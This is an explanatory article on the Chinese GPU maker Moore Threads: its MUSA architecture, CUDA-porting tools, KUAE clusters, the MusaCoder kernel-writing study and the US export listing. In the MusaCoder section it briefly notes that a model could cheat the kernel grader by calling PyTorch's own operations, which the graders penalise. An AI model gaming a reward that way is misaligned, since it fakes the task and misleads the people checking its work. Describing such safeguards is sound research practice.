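# Moore Threads: its MUSA GPUs, CUDA-compatible software and KUAE training clusters

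## The company, its GPU design and its first cards, 2020 to 2022

Moore Threads (摩尔线程) is a Beijing company that designs graphics processing units (GPUs), which run the same operation on many pieces of data at once. It sells gaming and workstation cards, cards for training and running AI models, and AI clusters under the name KUAE. All of them share one architecture, MUSA, which comes with its own programming language, compiler and libraries. Moore Threads modelled these on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its own GPUs, so that programs written for Nvidia hardware can run on MUSA GPUs with little change. Since October 2022, US export rules have limited which Nvidia chips Chinese firms can buy, which gives Chinese AI developers a strong reason to want a substitute.

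Zhang Jianzhong founded Moore Threads after about fifteen years at Nvidia, where he was a global vice-president and ran the China business. The founding is usually dated to October 2020, but according to the prospectus for the company's Shanghai share listing, *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书* (2025), it registered on 11 June that year. Early backers included Sequoia Capital China, GGV Capital, Shenzhen Capital Group, Tencent and ByteDance, and a funding round in November 2021 raised US$313 million. In 2022 the company spent 1.12 billion yuan on research and development, against revenue of 46 million yuan, and it had 1,084 employees at the end of the year.

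### What training asks of a GPU

The hardware handles a language model mostly as large tables of numbers, called parameters. A training program feeds text through the model in small pieces called tokens and compares the model's prediction of each next token with the actual one. It then works backwards through the tables to calculate how to adjust each parameter to improve the prediction. Nearly all of this is matrix multiplication, which breaks into millions of small calculations that don't depend on each other.

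An ordinary processor (CPU) has a few fast, complex cores. According to AMD's *Introduction to the HIP programming model*, a GPU has hundreds or thousands of simpler cores that run at lower clock speeds, and groups of threads carry out the same operation together. The function that all those threads run is called a kernel. A programmer writes it as code for a single thread and launches it over thousands. JAX's *Writing Mosaic GPU kernels with Pallas* describes how this works on Nvidia's chips. Each block of threads stays on one section of the GPU, shares a small pool of fast memory there, and runs in groups of 32.

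A common estimate puts the number of arithmetic operations in a training run at 6 × parameters × tokens. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. The backward pass takes four, because the program has to work out how the error depends on each layer's inputs and, separately, on each parameter. The estimate ignores the part of the model's attention step that grows with the length of the text. In a mixture-of-experts model, only the parameters used for each token count, so a model with 100 billion parameters that uses 10 billion per token needs about as much arithmetic as an ordinary 10-billion-parameter model.

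Training a 7-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens takes 4.2 × 10²² operations. The MTT S80, the company's main card of 2022, peaks at 14.7 trillion operations per second (14.7 TFLOPS), so a single S80 would need about ninety years at full speed.

No card runs at full speed for long. The usual measure of the loss is model FLOPs utilisation, or MFU, the share of the hardware's peak that goes into the model's own training arithmetic:

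MFU = (6 × active parameters × tokens per second) ÷ (number of cards × peak rate per card)

If 1,000 cards with a peak of 100 TFLOPS each train a 10-billion-parameter model on 600,000 tokens per second, MFU is 36%. Work that the cards repeat to save memory doesn't count towards MFU, and neither does time they spend waiting.

A card's peak throughput depends on the number format. FP32 stores each number in 32 bits, FP16 and BF16 use 16, and FP8 uses 8. Smaller formats are less precise, but their numbers take up less memory and less time to move, and a chip with circuits for them can process more per second. Moore Threads lists its later S4000 card at 25 TFLOPS in FP32 and 98 in BF16. BF16 is popular for training because it has fewer digits of precision than FP32 but keeps its range, so very small corrections are less likely to round to zero than in FP16.

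Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a GPU can move data to and from its own memory, often limits performance before arithmetic speed does. The S80 can move 448 GB per second. Adding two long lists of FP32 numbers means moving 12 bytes for every addition (two numbers in, one out), which limits the card to about 37 billion additions per second, a quarter of one per cent of its peak. Matrix multiplication can avoid this limit because each number, once loaded, is used in many products. A good kernel largely works by keeping numbers close to the cores for as long as they are needed.

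Training speed also depends on the links between cards, because slow links leave the cores idle. In the simplest arrangement, each card holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the text. After every step, the cards must combine their corrections to the model before any of them can continue. For the 7-billion-parameter model in a 16-bit format, each card produces 14 GB of corrections per step.

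Nvidia and its users have been writing CUDA kernels for nearly two decades. PyTorch, the framework most researchers use to build models, calls Nvidia's tuned libraries for matrix multiplication and for exchanging data among cards. A rival chip starts without any of this software, however fast its circuits are. In its prospectus, Moore Threads describes CUDA's position as a monopoly and lists it among the company's competitive weaknesses. The company therefore decided to make MUSA resemble CUDA.

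### One chip for everything

Moore Threads chose to build what it calls a "full-function" GPU rather than leave out whatever AI doesn't need. By its definition, a single chip must handle AI, 3D graphics, scientific computing with physical simulation, and high-resolution video, and it must support number formats from 64-bit floating point down to 8-bit integers. Cambricon, a Chinese rival, concentrates on AI chips, and AMD keeps separate architectures for computing and graphics.

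Moore Threads gives two main technical reasons for building GPUs that handle graphics as well as AI. Programmable general-purpose cores can adapt when AI methods change, whereas an AI-only chip fixes more of its logic in advance. A chip with the same range of abilities as Nvidia's can also run more existing software. Graphics also gave the company something to sell straight away. In 2022 its largest customer bought 30.5 million yuan of desktop graphics chips, two-thirds of the company's sales that year.

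Texture units, raster units (which turn triangles into pixels) and video circuits take up chip area but don't help with matrix multiplication. How much area they take up is hard to estimate. TechPowerUp's database lists 22 billion transistors for the S80's chip but no die size. Even the transistor count may be unreliable, because the same entry lists 8,192 cores, which is the prospectus figure for the chip's successor. Moore Threads never removed the graphics hardware. Its 2024 chip, meant for training large models, still has 512 raster units and 512 texture units, as many as the chip before it.

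Graphics added to the company's work because it had to write drivers for Windows and several versions of Linux as well as all its AI software. By mid-2025 it held 80 patents on 3D rendering architecture and 42 on AI acceleration, though patents are a crude measure of work. AI products brought in more money, with sales of about 1 billion yuan from 2022 to mid-2025, compared with about 0.3 billion for professional and desktop graphics together. The company's research budget in 2024 was 1.36 billion yuan (roughly US$190 million), while Nvidia spent US$12.9 billion, according to the company's prospectus. Graphics gave Moore Threads early revenue and a foothold in the market but took a lot of effort, and nobody can know whether the company would have got further by making only AI products.

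### MUSA and its generations

MUSA first stood for Moore Threads Unified System Architecture. Pandaily's *Moore Threads CEO Announces Launch of Next-Generation GPU Architecture and Full-Stack Strategy* and the notes to Moore Threads' matrix multiplication library, *MUTLASS 0.3.0* (2025), expand it as Meta-computing Unified System Architecture. This newer expansion fits the prospectus, which calls the programmable units "meta-computing cores" (元计算核心).

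These cores work on the same principle as AMD's and Nvidia's, with many threads executing one instruction. The chip also has tensor cores, which multiply small matrices in mixed formats, and fixed circuits for graphics and video. A scheduler divides these resources according to the job, so AI training gets tensor cores first and rendering gets the fixed graphics circuits. Data travel between the card's main memory and the cores through several levels of cache and an on-chip network that all the engines share. Registers and shared memory are closest to the cores. The *MCC User Manual*, Moore Threads' handbook for the MUSA compiler, describes settings that let programmers limit register use and speed up access to shared memory.

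The company names its generations after famous views of West Lake in Hangzhou. The last column gives the label programmers use to choose which chip to compile for.

| Generation | Year | Lead card | Compiler target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudi (苏堤) | 2021 | MTT S2000 | mp_10 |
| Chunxiao (春晓) | 2022 | MTT S80 | mp_21 |
| Quyuan (曲院) | 2023 | MTT S4000 | mp_22 |
| Pinghu (平湖) | 2024 | MTT S5000 | mp_31 |
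| Huagang (花港) | 2025 (announced) | – | – |

For the first four, the year is when the working chip came back from the factory or when the chip was made public, and cards could follow later. The compiler handbook matches Sudi to mp_10. *MUTLASS 代码使用指南*, a Moore Threads programming guide, matches Quyuan and the S4000 to 22 and the S5000 to 31, and the prospectus lists Pinghu as the S5000's chip. The match for Chunxiao relies on an outside project. Build notes in *musa*, a change to the open-source program llama.cpp, list the S80 as version 2.1, and mp_21 is one of the targets in the company's handbook. Neither company manual has a target for Huagang, which Tom's Hardware's *Moore Threads unveils next-gen gaming GPU with 15x performance* described as the basis of one gaming chip and one AI chip.

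Over the first four generations, the number of ordinary cores rose from 2,048 to 8,192, and the number of tensor cores rose from 16 to 512. The company kept its graphics hardware, but most of the growth was for AI.

### The first cards

Moore Threads announced two cards at the end of March 2022, both using the Sudi chip. The MTT S60, for desktop computers, had 2,048 cores, 8 GB of memory and a stated FP32 performance of 6 TFLOPS. The MTT S2000, for servers, had 4,096 cores, 32 GB of memory and 272 GB/s of memory bandwidth. These figures are double what one Sudi chip offers, so the card evidently carries two. The company advertised 12 TFLOPS for the S2000 but later gave 10.4 in its prospectus. Sudi has no circuits for 64-bit floating point, so this first "full-function" chip did not meet the definition the company now uses. According to the compiler handbook, a software library emulates the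 missing circuits, which makes programs larger and compile times long.

The MTT S80, a gaming card with the Chunxiao chip, followed later in 2022 at 2,999 yuan. It has 4,096 cores running at 1.8 GHz, and TechInsights' *Deep Dive Teardown of the Moore Threads MTT S80 M2008 Graphics Card* lists 16 GB of Samsung memory, 448 GB/s of bandwidth and a board power of 255 W. It was the first gaming card to use PCIe 5, then the newest version of the slot that connects a card to the rest of the computer. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese-Made PCIe 5.0 Gaming GPU Benchmarks Emerge* gave the launch figure of 14.4 TFLOPS in FP32, which on paper puts the S80 between Nvidia's RTX 3060 (12.7) and RTX 3060 Ti (16.2). The prospectus gives 14.7, which matches 4,096 cores doing two operations per cycle at 1.8 GHz.

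The S80 performed poorly in games. At launch Moore Threads spoke of up to 60 games, but its official support list had only 11, according to 3DTested's *First China-Designed Gaming GPU Besieged by Bugs*. The reviewer BullsLab could run only games that use DirectX 9, an old version of Microsoft's interface between games and graphics hardware. In those tests, as summarised in Tom's Hardware's *China's Moore Threads MTT S80 GPU Lags Behind GT 1030*, the S80 often ran at half the speed of Nvidia's entry-level GT 1030. It drew 252 W on average, compared with 30 W for the GT 1030, according to Club386's *Chinese MTT S80 graphics card tested on ten games showing lacklustre performance*.

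In 2023 the Japanese site PC Watch compared the S80 with the GTX 1050 Ti, a 2016 Nvidia card with about a seventh of the S80's peak arithmetic throughput. According to TweakTown's *Moore Threads MTT S80 benchmarked, less than GeForce GTX 1050 Ti performance*, the S80 ran Payday 2 at 72.6 frames per second, compared with 104.3 on the GTX 1050 Ti. The S80 was also slower in Final Fantasy XIV, at 32.8 compared with 55.5, and in the driving game Assetto Corsa, at 3.5 compared with 318.9.

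The MTT S80 ranged from 70% of its rival's speed to 1%, whereas a chip that was simply slow would lag by a similar margin everywhere. T0@st, in *Moore Threads MTT S80 GPU Benchmarked by PC Watch Japan*, reported a measured 14.2 TFLOPS, about 97% of the specification, so the arithmetic units worked. The weak part was the driver, the software that translates a game's drawing commands into instructions for the GPU. When the driver translates badly or has to work around a feature it lacks, thousands of cores sit idle.

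Some reviewers suspected another cause. TechPowerUp (2024) repeated speculation that Chunxiao is a reworked version of PowerVR, a graphics design that the British firm Imagination licenses to other companies. Moore Threads describes the architecture as its own. It paid an unnamed supplier 70 million yuan for design licences in 2022, but chip companies normally license some parts of their chips, so the payment doesn't show whether Chunxiao is based on PowerVR.

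Better drivers brought large gains, further evidence that software had been limiting performance. In February 2024 the Chinese publication EJ Hardware tested driver version 240.90 and, as TechPowerUp reported, found that speeds roughly doubled in the 3DMark Fire Strike benchmark and in games including DOTA 2 and League of Legends, but changed little in Genshin Impact. The card was still far slower than an RTX 3060. A month later the German site ComputerBase tested an imported S80. According to TweakTown's *AMD's Ryzen 8000G with integrated Radeon graphics outperforms China's Moore Threads*, the card did best in DOTA 2, but even there it trailed the graphics built into AMD's Ryzen 7 8700G processor.

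The company claimed a further 120% improvement in games for driver version 290.100, according to T0@st in *Moore Threads Claims 120% Gaming Performance Improvement for MTT S Series GPUs*. In its prospectus, it claims a fivefold gain over two years. The two updates combined would multiply performance by a little over four, so a fivefold gain is believable for some games, from a very low base. Basic faults lasted a long time, though. In October 2024, Geeks3D's *Moore Threads MTT S80 Graphics Card Tested (3DMark, FurMark)* (2024) recorded an idle power draw of 116 W with the test driver 270.90, with the card's clock stuck at 1,800 MHz. The tester guessed that the driver was at fault.

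The S80 was poorly suited to training large models, regardless of its driver. Its specifications show no BF16 support, an FP16 rate no higher than its FP32 rate, and no direct link to other cards. The 16-bit weights of a 7-billion-parameter model alone would fill 14 GB of its 16 GB of memory.

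## How CUDA programs are made to run on MUSA, 2022 to 2026

Moore Threads has written a counterpart for each main layer of the Nvidia software that PyTorch programs rely on, usually with the same functions under slightly different names.

| Layer | Nvidia | Moore Threads |
|---|---|---|
| Driver functions | names starting with `cu` | names starting with `mu` |
| Runtime functions | names starting with `cuda` | names starting with `musa` |
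| Compiler | nvcc | mcc |
| Matrix multiplication | cuBLAS | muBLAS |
| Other neural-network operations | cuDNN | muDNN |
| Templates for custom matrix kernels | CUTLASS | MUTLASS |
| Data exchange among cards | NCCL | MCCL |
| PyTorch support | torch.cuda | torch_musa |

The driver controls the card. A program that calls it directly has to initialise the GPU and manage its own context, which holds the program's state on the card. According to Moore Threads' *MUSA Runtime API 指南*, the runtime suits most programs better because it does this automatically at the first call.

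muBLAS and muDNN contain finished kernels, and new kinds of model can require changes to them. When Moore Threads adapted Alibaba's Qwen3.5 to its S5000 card, it improved the way muDNN processes long sequences, according to TechNode's *Moore Threads completes full adaptation of Qwen3.5 model* (2026). MUTLASS is for programmers who need a matrix kernel that the libraries lack. They can use it to attach a follow-up step, such as adding a bias, to the multiplication itself, which saves a trip to the card's main memory. It needs the tensor cores of the S4000 or S5000, and the earliest version that Moore Threads lists dates from September 2024.

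The plug-in torch_musa adds Moore Threads cards to PyTorch as a new type of device. Its version numbers follow PyTorch's. *torch_musa Release v2.9.0*, from March 2026, added another way to split long texts across cards. It also fixed a fault that made batch normalisation, a common neural-network operation, return invalid numbers.

Developers rarely train or serve a large model with PyTorch alone. Megatron-LM, originally from Nvidia, splits training across many cards, and vLLM runs trained models for many users at once. Both now work on MUSA. Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) used Megatron to train models of 9 and 27 billion parameters on S5000 cards for *MusaCoder*, a Moore Threads project. The MUSA version of vLLM uses torchada, an adapter that redirects PyTorch's CUDA calls.

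### How mcc builds a program

A CUDA source file mixes ordinary C++ for the CPU with kernels, the functions that run on the GPU. Moore Threads built its compiler, mcc, on LLVM 14, an open-source compiler toolkit. According to the company's manual, mcc compiles each file twice. One pass translates the GPU functions into machine code for the card. The other compiles the CPU code and embeds the finished GPU code in it as constant data, producing a single executable. When the program launches a kernel, the runtime and driver extract the GPU code and send it to the card.

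A programmer can name several chips, and the executable then contains a separate version of the GPU code for each. The compiler differs from nvcc in small ways. For example, Moore Threads' *C++ 语言支持* lists C++14 as the default language version, while nvcc defaults to C++17, so newer code may need an extra compiler option.

### Three ways to move existing code

Musify's `musify-text` command rewrites source code by replacing CUDA names with MUSA ones, according to the guide *Musify工具的安装和使用* ("Installing and using Musify"). The command depends on a library that searches text for many terms at once, which suggests that it swaps names without analysing what the code does. It can also convert MUSA code back to CUDA.

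The following CUDA program, `add.cu`, is modelled on a MUSA example in AII-SDU's online guide to Moore Threads' platform. It adds two lists of 4,096 numbers.

```cpp
#include <cuda_runtime.h>
#include <cstdio>

__global__ void add(int *a, const int *b) {
    int i = blockIdx.x * blockDim.x + threadIdx.x;
    a[i] = a[i] + b[i];
}

int main() {
    const int n = 4096;
    const size_t bytes = n * sizeof(int);
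    static int ha[n], hb[n];
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) { ha[i] = i; hb[i] = 2 * i; }

    int *da, *db;
    cudaMalloc(&da, bytes);
    cudaMalloc(&db, bytes);
    cudaMemcpy(da, ha, bytes, cudaMemcpyHostToDevice);
    cudaMemcpy(db, hb, bytes, cudaMemcpyHostToDevice);
    add<<<n / 256, 256>>>(da, db);
    cudaMemcpy(ha, da, bytes, cudaMemcpyDeviceToHost);
    printf("%d\n", ha[100]);
    cudaFree(da);
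    cudaFree(db);
}
```

The CPU code copies both lists to the card, launches 16 blocks of 256 threads and copies the result back. Each thread adds one pair of numbers. On a Linux machine with the MUSA software in its usual place, these commands convert, compile and run the program:

```bash
export PATH=/usr/local/musa/bin:/usr/local/musa/tools:$PATH
export LD_LIBRARY_PATH=/usr/local/musa/lib:$LD_LIBRARY_PATH
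musify-text --inplace add.cu
mcc -x musa add.cu -lmusart -L/usr/local/musa/lib -O2 -o add
./add
```

The two `export` lines make the MUSA tools and libraries available. Musify then changes `cudaMalloc` to `musaMalloc`, `cudaMemcpy` to `musaMemcpy`, and so on. The kernel stays the same because MUSA uses the same keywords, thread numbering and launch syntax as CUDA. `-x musa` is necessary because the file name still ends in `.cu`, and `-lmusart` links the MUSA runtime. The program prints 300, the sum of 100 and 200. According to version 3.1.0 of the manual, mcc builds for the chips of the S80 and S4000 by default.

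Real programs don't always convert so cleanly. Cheng and colleagues used Musify to convert a set of example kernels, then compiled and tested every result and kept only those that passed.

mcc's wrapper mode makes the conversion unnecessary. The programmer leaves the CUDA names in the file and links a library called cuda2musa in place of the MUSA runtime:

```bash
mcc add.cu -mtgpu -cuda_wrapper -lcuda2musa \
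    -L/usr/local/musa/lib -O2 -o add
```

This suits a team that wants to keep one set of source files for both brands of card.

Most AI researchers write Python and never call the CUDA runtime themselves. Their programs can import torchada and go on calling `tensor.cuda()`, which then sends the data to the Moore Threads card. If a program selects NCCL to connect several cards, torchada substitutes MCCL. The redirection happens while the program runs and usually adds less than 200 nanoseconds per call, according to Moore Threads' *torchada*, compared with at least 5,000 for launching a typical kernel.

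Moore Threads advertises torchada as needing "zero code changes", but its own notes list exceptions. A check for whether a device's type is "cuda" returns false, because the type is now "musa". The function `torch.cuda.is_available()` also returns false, deliberately, so that programs can tell the two platforms apart. Many PyTorch programs use that function to decide whether to run on the GPU, so they would silently fall back to the CPU until someone edited them. Several projects have made the edits and adopted torchada, including SGLang, another program for serving models. Work on the image generator ComfyUI was still in progress.

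### The llama.cpp port

The open-source program llama.cpp, which runs language models on ordinary computers, already had a large body of CUDA code. In *feat*, a code contribution from Moore Threads, Xiaodong Ye made that code compile for MUSA without converting the files. Ye added a table of about 120 substitutions to a shared header file. When someone builds the program with `make GGML_MUSA=1`, mcc replaces nvcc as the compiler, and the table turns each CUDA name into its MUSA equivalent. llama.cpp already supported AMD cards through a similar table, and Ye kept part of the new one in the same order.

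Most of the work was renaming, but some features had no working equivalent. Ye switched off a memory pool that relies on virtual memory and replaced one method of copying data between cards with a simpler one. In a routine that multiplies many matrices in one batch, Ye added a line that stops the program if execution reaches it.

Ye also had to replace three small functions that work on four bytes at a time. Ye rewrote the two that compare bytes as short loops. For the third, which subtracts bytes, Ye substituted a MUSA function that stops at the largest or smallest possible value, whereas the CUDA original wraps around. The results differ only if a subtraction overflows, and a compiler can't check for that. AMD's *Llama.cpp Meets Instinct* still listed MUSA among the program's supported platforms in 2025.

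### What compatibility leaves out

All of these methods start from source code. A compiled CUDA program contains machine code for particular Nvidia chips, and often PTX, an intermediate assembly language. *Understanding PTX, the Assembly Language of CUDA GPU Computing* explains that Nvidia's driver translates PTX into machine code for chips released after the program. A Moore Threads card can't run Nvidia machine code, and its driver doesn't use PTX. Customers who have only the executable therefore depend on its publisher to make a MUSA version.

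Programmers sometimes write PTX directly into a CUDA source file to control the hardware more closely. Renaming functions doesn't convert these passages. SCALE, another compiler that builds CUDA programs for non-Nvidia GPUs, converts them automatically, according to its *Inline PTX support*. The mcc manual mentions no such conversion, so developers will probably have to rewrite the PTX by hand.

A CUDA program's speed doesn't carry over to MUSA either. A kernel tuned for an Nvidia chip may give correct answers on MUSA but leave much of the card idle. Programs can avoid this for the most heavily used operations by calling muBLAS or muDNN, which Moore Threads has tuned for its own chips, but custom kernels can still have the problem.

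MUSA also trails CUDA's newest features. Version 3.1.0 of the mcc manual gives CUDA 11.4, from 2021, as the level of compatibility. So does Moore Threads' manual for version 4.3, although the company was still updating that version in January 2026. For version 5.2.0, Moore Threads' *MUSA Runtime API Reference* defines compatibility by a list of supported functions and classes anything else in the header files as experimental. CUDA 11.4, the last stated level, understates what MUSA can do in some areas. For example, version 0.3.0 of MUTLASS multiplies FP8 matrices, which CUDA 11.4 could not.

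*Moore Threads MUSA*, the installation guide for RLinf, an outside project that trains robot-control models by reinforcement learning, shows some of the work that remains. Developers with Nvidia cards can install PyTorch from a public package index, but the guide says the MUSA build comes only in Moore Threads' container image, a packaged Linux system, so the whole installation has to take place inside it. The image includes a working version of FlashAttention, a fast attention kernel, but the Transformers library doesn't detect it, so users have to select a different attention method. RLinf also can't yet use vLLM or SGLang to generate training data on MUSA, because RLinf requires their CUDA builds, even though MUSA versions of both exist.

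Simulation causes more trouble. One of RLinf's robot simulators, ManiSkill, can run its physics on the GPU only through CUDA. On MUSA it must use the CPU, with one simulated environment per process, and it needs modified software from Moore Threads' images. The Moore Threads driver also lacks EGL, the interface that simulators use to draw scenes on a GPU without a screen, so the CPU must also do the drawing, even though all of the company's chips have graphics hardware. RLinf's training algorithms, settings and models work unchanged.

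### Nvidia's licence clause

In March 2024, Chinese media reported a clause in Nvidia's licence for CUDA 11.6 and later. Huanqiu's *摩尔线程声明:MUSA/MUSIFY未受英伟达CUDA兼容条款影响,开发者可放心使用* (2024) summarised it as barring users from reverse-engineering, decompiling or disassembling the output of Nvidia's development kit to translate it for other platforms. Moore Threads replied that the clause didn't affect MUSA or Musify. It said that it owned all the intellectual property in MUSA, that MUSA didn't depend on CUDA, and that Musify worked from C++ source code.

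The reply is persuasive given the clause's wording, because the output of Nvidia's kit means compiled programs and PTX. Musify and wrapper mode both start from code that a programmer wrote, and torchada redirects Python function calls, so none of them needs to take apart anything that nvcc produced. The clause would apply to a tool that translated compiled CUDA programs into MUSA machine code. It could also apply to a developer who disassembled a compiled Nvidia kernel to see how it worked and then wrote a MUSA version. Huanqiu reported no attempt by Nvidia to enforce the clause against Moore Threads.

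### Using AI to write the missing kernels

Moore Threads has far fewer engineers than Nvidia to write and tune kernels, so it has tried to automate the work. In April 2026 it introduced a coding agent, and the company's *【初级】使用 MUSACode* (2026) lists moving a CUDA kernel to MUSA as one of the agent's uses. In MusaCoder (June 2026), Cheng and colleagues trained two language models to read a PyTorch program and write a CUDA or MUSA kernel that does the same calculation.

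The researchers trained Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.6-27B on worked examples, including kernels with errors to find and repair. The models then wrote many solutions to each task. The researchers kept a varied set of correct ones for further training, because keeping only the best solution had made the models repeat a few templates.

The last stage was reinforcement learning. A system called MooreEval compiled each new kernel, ran it on random inputs, compared the results with PyTorch's and measured its speed. The score worked as follows:

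- −1 if the kernel failed to compile, crashed or gave only wrong answers
- −0.5 + 0.5*q* if it passed a fraction *q* of the tests
- 1 plus a bonus for speed if it passed them all

After a failed attempt, a model was given the error messages and could try again, up to three attempts in total. To keep it from relying on retries, the researchers based three-quarters of the main reward on the first attempt and the rest on the best attempt.

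A model can cheat at this task by calling PyTorch's existing matrix multiplication instead of writing a kernel. MooreEval therefore checks which PyTorch operations run. It allows operations such as reshaping or copying data, but gives a score of −1 to any solution that uses PyTorch for the calculation itself, even if the answer is right.

Cheng and colleagues report running all experiments on 512 S5000 cards, eight in each of 64 servers. Nvidia hardware was probably used too, because the training data include measurements from Nsight Compute, Nvidia's tool for profiling kernels on its GPUs. The paper doesn't name the GPU that ran the CUDA kernels.

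The main test was KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks ranging from single operations to whole neural networks. Each model had eight tries per task. "Faster" is the share of all tries that were correct and beat PyTorch's ordinary mode by more than 10%. All figures are percentages.

| Model | CUDA: solved within 8 tries | CUDA: correct tries | CUDA: faster | MUSA: solved within 8 tries | MUSA: correct tries | MUSA: faster |
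|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MusaCoder-27B | 93.2 | 88.6 | 15.0 | 92.4 | 81.7 | 12.5 |
| MusaCoder-9B | 83.6 | 77.2 | 5.4 | 84.4 | 72.3 | 6.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.2 | 77.3 | 11.8 | – | – | – |
| GLM-5.1 | 85.6 | 76.3 | 7.4 | 88.0 | 66.4 | 6.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 83.2 | 54.9 | 5.2 | 92.0 | 56.9 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B (before training) | 67.2 | 35.6 | 3.4 | – | – | – |
| Qwen3.5-9B (before training) | 23.6 | 7.1 | 0.9 | – | – | – |

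The training clearly improved correctness, especially for the smaller model, whose share of correct CUDA attempts rose from 7% to 77%. The paper reports speed inconsistently. Its text gives the 9B model a "faster" rate of 12.6% on CUDA, ahead of Claude Opus 4.7, but its results table gives 5.4%. The table is probably right, because its scores for the three difficulty levels average 5.4%.

On MUSA, the 27B MusaCoder model's main advantage over DeepSeek-V4-Pro was that a single try was much more likely to be correct. Within eight tries, the two solved almost the same share of tasks, and DeepSeek solved slightly more of the hardest ones. Cheng and colleagues didn't test Claude Opus 4.7 on MUSA.

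The MUSA speed results also lack a comparison with `torch.compile`, a harder baseline than PyTorch's ordinary mode. The ordinary mode runs operations one by one, while `torch.compile` can merge several into one kernel, which reduces memory traffic. On CUDA, the 27B model's "faster" rate falls from 15.0% to 9.2% when `torch.compile` is the baseline. Cheng and colleagues left this comparison out on MUSA because nobody had fully benchmarked `torch.compile` there. `torch.compile` does run on MUSA, though, since torch_musa 2.9.0 had added one of its modes three months earlier.

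KernelBench tests only indirectly whether AI can fill gaps in Moore Threads' libraries, because PyTorch can already do every task in it. The results still suggest that a model could draft many of the missing kernels, with automatic tests to catch the failures, but that it is much less likely to replace expert tuning. Only one in eight tries by the best model on MUSA beat ordinary PyTorch by 10%, and on whole neural networks only 3.3% did.

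## The US Entity List, the S4000 and the first KUAE clusters, 2023 and 2024

On 17 October 2023, the US Commerce Department added Moore Threads to its Entity List, a list of organisations to which exports need a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List Additions* (2023) names 13 Chinese entities involved in developing advanced computing chips. The US government said it was concerned that such chips can provide AI for weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons and high-tech surveillance. The notice contains no allegation that Moore Threads supplied chips for these purposes.

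Three of the 13 were Moore Threads companies, in Beijing, Chengdu and Shanghai. Two others, Light Cloud and Superburning Semiconductor, appear in the prospectus as firms in which Moore Threads holds shares. Most of the rest belonged to Biren, a rival Chinese GPU designer.

### What needs a licence

Suppliers need a licence to provide a listed company with anything that falls under the US Export Administration Regulations, which cover most American goods, software and technology, including ordinary items. Officials refuse licence applications by default. An interdepartmental committee can add a company to the list by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one.

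Moore Threads' entry is also marked "footnote 4", which extends the licence requirement to some goods made outside the US. Under this "foreign direct product rule", a chip made in Taiwan, for example, falls under US law if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if the factory or a major piece of its equipment is itself a product of such technology. Nearly every advanced chip factory meets one of these conditions. Foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, therefore need a US licence to send finished chips to Moore Threads, according to a summary by the law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed, *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule Regarding Advanced Computing*.

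The rule also covers transfers within China, so a Chinese foundry that uses American equipment legally needs a licence too, but the US has much less power over a sale between two Chinese companies.

### Supplies since the listing

Moore Threads designs its chips and pays other companies to make, package and test them. In its prospectus, it acknowledged that being on the Entity List limits its purchases of American production materials and its use of design tools and licensed chip designs that contain US technology. It had changed its supply arrangements in response and warned that new suppliers could cost more. The company repeated the warning in its annual report, *2025年年度报告* (2026), and said it would work more closely with suppliers in China and in regions that the restrictions don't cover.

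The company has also had to pay suppliers much earlier. Its prepayments rose from 76 million yuan at the end of 2023 to 567 million a year later and 1,135 million by mid-2025. Moore Threads attributes this to its growth and to changed conditions that require it to order ahead and pay part of the price in advance. Growth alone doesn't explain the increase, because prepayments rose more than sevenfold in 2024 while revenue rose three-and-a-half-fold.

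The listing hasn't stopped chips from reaching customers. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was 1.736 billion yuan, more than in the whole of 2025, according to Global Times' *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (2026). Gross profit fell from 71% of revenue in 2024 to 66% in 2025 and 57% in the first half of 2026. More expensive supplies may be one reason. Another may be that clusters include servers and network equipment that Moore Threads buys from other companies, which probably have lower profit margins than its own chips.

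It is less clear who makes the chips. Moore Threads left some information out of its annual report, under rules that allow this when disclosure could harm the company or its partners, and did not specify what it had left out. Outside databases list different manufacturing processes for the S4000, the company's main AI card of 2023. TechPowerUp lists a 12-nanometre process at the Taiwanese foundry TSMC, but it also gives the chip's name as Chunxiao, the older chip in the S80. EvoKernel's *摩尔线程 MTT S4000* lists a 7-nanometre process, which would pack the circuits more tightly.

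The export rules are a better clue to who made the later chips. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese GPU maker Moore Threads' MTLink fabric tech challenges Nvidia's NVLink* reported that the company had lost access to the advanced processes of TSMC, Intel and Samsung. A Chinese foundry is therefore the most likely manufacturer, and SMIC has the most advanced production lines in the country. Moore Threads has not confirmed this inference.

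Moore Threads doesn't single out memory in its warnings about the listing. The S4000 uses GDDR6, the type of memory used in gaming cards, while Nvidia's data-centre cards use faster high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The US restricted sales of HBM to China in December 2024, which matters more for the company's later cards than for the S4000.

### The MTT S4000

Moore Threads launched the S4000 in December 2023, two months after the listing, so it must have designed the chip before the restrictions began. The card has 48 GB of memory, 768 GB/s of memory bandwidth and a peak of 25 TFLOPS in FP32. It adds the BF16 support and direct links between cards that the S80 lacked. The company spent 772 million yuan developing the card's chip, Quyuan.

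Reports of the S4000's 16-bit performance differ by a factor of two. Wccftech's *Moore Threads Unveils MTT S4000 GPU* and TweakTown's *Moore Threads MTT S4000 48GB AI GPU* gave 100 TFLOPS, while TechPowerUp's *Moore Threads Launches MTT S4000 48 GB GPU for AI Training/Inference* (2023) gave 200. Moore Threads' product page, *MTT S4000*, gives no figure and marks the format only as "Supported".

The lower figure, 100 TFLOPS, is almost certainly right. Moore Threads elsewhere lists 98 TFLOPS for BF16. The card's 8,192 cores would reach 24.6 TFLOPS in FP32 at the 1.5 GHz listed in TechPowerUp's database, and four times that is about 98. The figure of 200 matches the card's rate for 8-bit integers, so TechPowerUp's article probably repeated the wrong number.

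Nvidia's A100 came out in 2020 but was still a common training card in 2023. The table compares the S4000 with the 80 GB A100 for Nvidia's own server boards.

| | MTT S4000 | Nvidia A100 80 GB |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 25 TFLOPS | 19.5 TFLOPS |
| BF16 | 98 TFLOPS | 312 TFLOPS |
| Memory | 48 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 768 GB/s | 2,039 GB/s |
| Link between cards | 240 GB/s | 600 GB/s |
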